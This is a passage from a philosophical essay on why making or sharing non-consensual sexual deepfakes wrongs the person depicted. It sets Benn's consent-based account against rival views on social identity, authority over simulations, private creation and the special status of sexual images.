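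How often she needs this repair depends on how well image generators can reproduce a real person's face from a name. In *NAMESAKES*, Alper, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) tested four generators on the names of 1,269 public figures, from celebrities to little-known people, and compared the resulting faces with real photographs. The likeness tended to be closer for more famous people. The researchers also tried slightly altered names, such as "Jolie Fuster" for Jodie Foster. When a generator could not link a name to a real person's face, it often produced a plausible invented one. All four generators came from the Stable Diffusion and Flux families and are no longer the newest, so the details may differ for current systems.

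When a generator produces a celebrity's face from her name alone, the likeness comes from photographs in its training data. The image is therefore materially connected to her, though indirectly, and Benn's argument can cover it without appealing to intention. The same generator probably cannot produce a private person's face from her name, so a convincing sexual image of her will usually start from her photograph, which makes it an ordinary deepfake. Images that deliberately resemble a real person but don't derive from any photograph of that person may well be as rare as Benn supposes.

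*The Disintegration of Free Speech* (2026), a legal paper, argues that sexual images that depict no real person cause none of the harms that motivate American laws against non-consensual pornography. Benn's account seems to lead to the same result, since there is no depicted person to wrong. But in another footnote she observes that generators make images from existing ones, including photographs of real people. If the link between photograph and output is never broken, she writes, anyone whose pictures helped to train a generator could object to any pornography it produces.

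This would mean that an image of an invented figure could wrong millions of people it doesn't resemble. Benn's pixel example suggests that the chain does sometimes break, and she doesn't say otherwise. Mai and colleagues cite a study that looked for near-copies of 350,000 heavily duplicated training images and found only 109. Most training photographs probably make a tiny difference to any particular output, so on Benn's sliding scale the people in them have at most a negligible claim over it.

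Some people in the training data have a much better complaint. Performers can object that developers are using their sexual footage for a purpose they never agreed to. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2023 study that found hundreds of images of child sexual abuse in an open dataset that developers had used to train popular image generators. The people in those images have a serious grievance against anyone who reuses the record of their abuse, whether or not a generator ever produces a picture that resembles them. Their grievance is about collecting the images and training on them, so it does not depend on a link between those images and every picture the generator later makes.

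## Rival explanations of the wrong and where they part from Benn

Nobody appears to have published a reply to Benn that names her. Neither James Ravi Kirkpatrick, a philosopher at Oxford, nor the bioethicist Joona Räsänen, in *OnlyFans and Deep Fake Porn* (2026), cites her paper. They and others explain the wrong differently from Benn, but they are not answering her, so any reply on her behalf has to be inferred from what she wrote.

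### Tampering with a social identity

Most of us care how other people see us, partly because it affects the kinds of relationships we can have with them. A doctor may want her patients to know her only as a doctor. Someone who sends them a convincing sexual video of her takes that choice away, even if the patients later learn that it is fake.

In 2023, the philosophers Daniel Story and Ryan Jenkins based an account of deepfakes on this interest. They argue that we each have a right that others not tamper with our social identity, and that anyone who distributes a deliberately false representation of us without our consent violates that right. Deepfakes are especially worrying because a video is harder to dismiss than a written rumour, and a false impression can outlast the correction.

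Adrienne de Ruiter (2021) holds a related view. She thinks deepfakes are morally suspect but not inherently wrong. On her account, a wrongful deepfake is wrong mainly because it uses digital data of someone's face or voice to portray them in a way they would be unwilling to be portrayed. She argues that protection against this should be a fundamental moral right because our faces and voices are so closely tied to our identity.

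De Ruiter's test is whether the person would object, whereas Benn's is whether the person agreed. The difference matters when someone was never asked but would not have minded, such as an actor who finds sexual deepfakes of himself funny. Benn's account implies that the maker wronged him anyway, much as a neighbour wrongs you by taking your car without asking, even if you would gladly have lent it. This is plausible, but the wrong seems slight in both cases. Unwillingness may therefore make the wrong more serious, even if Benn is right that the lack of consent is enough to wrong someone.

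Neither rival account easily explains why making a deepfake for private use would be wrong. Story and Jenkins accept this. They hold that tampering requires an intention to alter someone's social identity, which a man who makes a deepfake for himself need not have. They worry that making it may change how he treats the person depicted, but they think it is "not obvious" that he does anything inherently wrong. De Ruiter's wording could cover private creation, because it is possible to portray someone against her will without an audience. But if the right is meant to protect social identity, it is hard to see how an image that nobody else sees could threaten that identity.

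This is a weakness only if private creation wrongs someone. Story and Jenkins offer more than Benn in one respect, because they explain which of the depicted person's interests is at stake. Benn says that making the image requires consent, but doesn't say what the requirement protects.

### Usurped authority

Kirkpatrick thinks that privately creating a deepfake wrongs the person depicted, and he looks for an explanation that doesn't depend on anyone seeing the image. He starts from other wrongs that do no harm. A trespasser who crosses your land and leaves no trace wrongs you, and so does a friend who promises not to photograph you and then secretly does. Following the philosopher David Owens, he explains these cases by saying that authority over what others may do with what is ours matters to us for its own sake. He argues that we have the same interest in authority over our faces and voices,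 which software can now use as raw material for new performances.

Kirkpatrick illustrates the point with a forged cheque. Suppose A owes B £50 and intends to pay. Before A can write a cheque, B steals A's chequebook, forges A's signature on a cheque for exactly £50 and cashes it. B has received only what he was owed, but he has still wronged A, because it was up to A to authorise the payment. Kirkpatrick adds that B would have wronged A even if B had died before cashing the cheque.

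He then describes a pornographic actor who has performed in a scene and agreed to its release. A deepfaker hires a body double to re-enact the scene frame by frame and replaces the double's face with the actor's. The result looks exactly like the original, so it gives viewers no new or false beliefs about what the actor does. Kirkpatrick thinks the deepfaker has still wronged the actor by forging a performance. If so, the wrong cannot be that the deepfake gives people a false idea of who the actor is.

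Story and Jenkins could reply that the copy passes for a recording the actor never made, and Kirkpatrick accepts that it is misleading in that way. But this falsehood would hardly change how anyone sees the actor, so it is a poor example of tampering with a social identity. Benn does not discuss such a case, but she could agree with Kirkpatrick about it, because the copy is a new sexual image of an identifiable person and consent to one sexual image does not extend to another.

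The cheque analogy is less helpful for deepfakes made for private use. B meant the bank to treat the forgery as A's own act, but a man who makes a deepfake for himself doesn't intend anyone to believe that the woman in it did what it shows. He is more like someone who practises a friend's signature at home and throws the paper away, which hardly seems to wrong the friend. Kirkpatrick would say that deception is beside the point, since a forgery is still wrong if the bank spots it, just as a watermark doesn't make a deepfake acceptable. That is true, but a forger the bank catches was still trying to use A's signature to get paid.

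Kirkpatrick also has to avoid giving us authority over every use of our image, since he accepts that people may show a hairdresser a stranger's photograph, paint a celebrity from a published picture or caricature a politician without permission. He therefore gives us authority over simulations of us, but not over uses or depictions, in which someone refers to a person or interprets them. A painter works through her own skill and perception, and the painting is her statement about the sitter. Deepfake software simulates the person by processing data from their face to produce what looks like their own performance.

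Kirkpatrick's distinction between a painting and a simulation leads to different verdicts from Benn's. Suppose an artist uses a stranger's holiday photograph to make a lifelike sexual painting of them. For Kirkpatrick, the painting doesn't violate the stranger's authority, because it is the product of the artist's own work. Benn's argument suggests that it needed the stranger's consent, since it is sexual, recognisable and derived from a photograph, though she does not discuss paintings of this kind. But Kirkpatrick's account counts against an unauthorised AI-generated video of the stranger playing the piano, while Benn has no general objection to such videos.

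A sexual photomontage made with scissors and glue is a hard case for Kirkpatrick, because it involves no algorithm and plenty of manual work but contains the person's actual photographed face. He could condemn it by appealing to the broader authority over intimate images that he uses to explain why hidden filming is wrong. Benn doesn't need this further appeal, because she treats AI as one more way of doctoring a photograph.

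### Does private creation wrong anyone?

On both Benn's account and Kirkpatrick's, the man in Öhman's example wrongs the woman whose video he uses, although she can never find out. In *Pornographic Deep Fakes*, Tsachi Keren-Paz (2025), a professor of private law at the University of Sheffield, argues in detail that someone who, like this man, makes a deepfake only for his own use should not be liable in tort, the law under which people sue for civil wrongs. He would, however, make those who distribute deepfakes liable for breach of privacy, and tentatively extends this to images that they openly label as fake.

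Keren-Paz's argument begins with physical boundaries. Hacking a phone or filming up someone's skirt crosses one, while imagining someone undressed does not. A private deepfake falls in between, because it exists outside the maker's head but making it need not intrude on anyone. He places it closer to fantasy. People already act physically on their fantasies without wronging those they fantasise about, and he does not see why producing an image should be different. He also thinks regulating such images would be oppressive, because it would interfere with the maker's privacy, sexual autonomy and freedom of expression.

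Keren-Paz adds two qualifications. If the image gets out, the maker should be liable even if he released it by mistake, and arguably even if someone else did. Keren-Paz compares the maker to the owner of a reservoir, who must pay if the water escapes and floods a neighbour's land. The maker might also be liable if the person depicted learns that the image exists, even if nobody has distributed it.

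The last qualification is in tension with the exemption. When a man tells a colleague that he has made a sexual deepfake of her, telling her may itself be harassment. But if she instead came across the file on a shared computer, she would presumably be upset by what he did, and her reaction makes most sense if he had wronged her before she found out. This is a reason to think that private creation is wrong, but not a conclusive one. She might be just as upset to find a diary describing his fantasies about her, and it is less clear that writing the diary wronged her.

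Kirkpatrick argues that deepfakes differ from fantasies because a deepfake is a lasting object outside the maker's mind. A diary is also a lasting object outside its writer's mind, so this cannot be the whole difference. A better answer is that the deepfake contains something taken from the woman's own photograph. Benn does not discuss fantasy, but she could give this answer using her idea of a material connection. It would not persuade someone who thinks a woman has no more right to control a public photograph of herself than to control someone's memory of seeing her.

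Both sides accept that people can wrong others without harming them. Keren-Paz says someone who sexually assaults an unconscious person clearly wrongs them, even if the victim never learns of it. Kirkpatrick concedes that judgements about private deepfakes are less firm than those about such assaults. He calls this a "genuine intuition stalemate" and offers his theory mainly to people who already think private creation is wrong.

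Surveys can at least show how many people share that judgement. In 2024, Natalie Grace Brigham and colleagues asked 315 people in the United States about hypothetical deepfakes of themselves, made without their consent. Respondents strongly opposed making them and opposed sharing them even more, especially when they were sexual. Some were more tolerant of people who only sought them out.

Keren-Paz cites two other surveys, which compared deepfakes with real intimate images. Matthew Kugler and Carly Pace found in 2021 that people considered sexual deepfakes as harmful as real images shared without consent, and slightly more blameworthy. Respondents still blamed the makers of deepfakes that were labelled as fake. In a 2024 survey in ten countries, however, Rebecca Umbach and colleagues found that people thought sharing real images deserved criminal punishment more than sharing deepfakes did.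 The more recent study by Henry and colleagues also found that what the maker did with the image mattered.

All the rival accounts can explain why sharing seems worse than making. Benn holds that a maker who also shares the image without consent commits a further wrong, while Story and Jenkins hold that only distribution is clearly wrong in itself. The opposition to making deepfakes among Brigham's survey respondents fits Benn's view better. But people who imagine a deepfake of themselves also imagine knowing about it, and they may worry that it will leak. A fairer test would be to ask people whether making a deepfake that is certain to stay secret wrongs the person depicted.

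Lawyers have also disagreed about whether privately making pornographic deepfakes should be a crime. In 2022 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, recommended against criminalising it after the people it consulted were divided. Parliament later voted to make it a crime.

### The deepfake and the apple

In 2024 Giorgia Meloni, the Italian prime minister, sought €100,000 in damages over pornographic deepfakes of her that had appeared online. Räsänen asks us to compare these with a deepfake of Meloni eating an apple. She would not have consented to either kind, yet almost everyone would consider the pornographic ones much worse. If missing consent were the whole explanation, he argues, both kinds would be equally bad, so the difference must have something to do with sex.

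This creates a dilemma for people who accept online sex work, such as selling sexual videos on OnlyFans. Räsänen thinks they would plausibly defend it by saying that sex is no big deal and can be casual, public or simply a job. But then it is hard to explain why a sexual deepfake is so much worse than one about an apple. If they say instead that sex is special because it is a private expression of love, then people who sell sexual videos of themselves seem to do something wrong too.

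Räsänen wants to show that a common combination of views is inconsistent, not to attack sex work or defend deepfakes. He adapts the philosopher David Benatar's 2002 argument that people who see nothing wrong with casual sex cannot fully explain why rape is so wrong.

An obvious reply is that a pornographic deepfake damages Meloni's reputation and the apple does not. Räsänen answers with an imaginary racist society in which a fake video of someone talking to a person of another race would ruin his reputation. We would blame the racism there, and he thinks we should likewise blame contempt for people who appear in pornography. He also rejects the view that sexual deepfakes are worse only for people who regard sex as special. It would imply that a deepfake of an OnlyFans performer is less wrong than one of Meloni, which he doubts many people believe.

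The philosopher Fiona Woollard replied to Benatar in 2019. As Räsänen reports her argument, a lack of consent makes sex impermissible and also changes what someone is doing, so people can treat sex casually when they choose it and still regard rape as a grave wrong. Woollard adds that rape is worse than other forms of coercion to the extent that sexual autonomy matters more than other kinds of autonomy.

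Räsänen replies that she does not adequately explain why sexual autonomy matters more. The reason cannot simply be that sex involves our bodies, since grabbing someone's breast is worse than grabbing their arm. He concludes that the best explanation is that sex is special, which brings back the objection to OnlyFans.

This last step is too quick. It may matter a great deal who makes decisions about our sexual lives, even if there is nothing wrong with deciding to have sex casually or in public. Similarly, a patient who tells the whole internet about her illness does nothing wrong, but a nurse who posts the same information seriously wrongs her, and much more than if he had posted her shoe size. We don't conclude that patients ought to keep their illnesses secret. Likewise, we can think that control over sexual images is especially important and that OnlyFans performers are exercising it.

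### What makes sexual images special?

The comparison with medicine offers a way out of the dilemma, but it leaves Räsänen's question about sexual autonomy unanswered. Control over medical information is important because other people can use it to humiliate us or deny us work. Benn doesn't similarly explain why control over sexual images is important. She asserts that making them creates a "special demand for consent" and leaves the special features of sexual consent outside the scope of her paper.

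This is a serious gap, because Benn needs to establish that sexual images require consent when most images do not, not just that they are worse than other images when both are made without consent. She suggests that using someone's picture to advertise a product or illustrate a story about obesity may also require consent, so a deepfake of Meloni eating an apple might need her permission if it were used to sell apples. But Benn does not say what such uses have in common with pornography.

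She could appeal to her point that nobody else can consent to sex on our behalf. This would make sexual consent special without implying that sex has to be private or loving, so she could reject the half of Räsänen's dilemma that implies that OnlyFans is wrong. However, the point explains only how sexual consent works, and Räsänen could still ask why it works that way.

Story and Jenkins can explain the apple case more easily. They think silly deepfakes, such as one that puts Jim Carrey's face on Tobey Maguire in a dull scene from *Spider-Man*, are innocuous because they have no social significance. A fake video of Meloni eating an apple would not affect her relationships with other people either, whereas a sexual one might. This explanation depends on how people in our society treat sex and requires no deeper theory of why sex is special. But it works only for images that other people see.

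Kirkpatrick has the opposite difficulty. His right against simulation covers a deepfake that nobody else sees, but it also covers the apple, because the software processes Meloni's face in both cases. He draws on the philosopher Rae Langton's argument that pornography can subordinate women, and says that a private sexual deepfake expresses domination and disregard for the person in it. This might explain why sexual deepfakes are worse, but he would have to say why using someone's face for sexual pleasure shows more disregard than using it for a joke, which is close to Räsänen's original question.

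Benn wants to condemn private sexual deepfakes without requiring consent for most other images, so neither explanation is enough for her. She might do better to develop Woollard's idea of sexual autonomy. Part of that autonomy is deciding whether to take part in other people's sexual lives, and someone who makes pornography of us arguably makes that decision for us, even if we never find out. But someone who fantasises about us seems to make the same decision, so Benn would have to explain why it matters so much more when they use our photograph.
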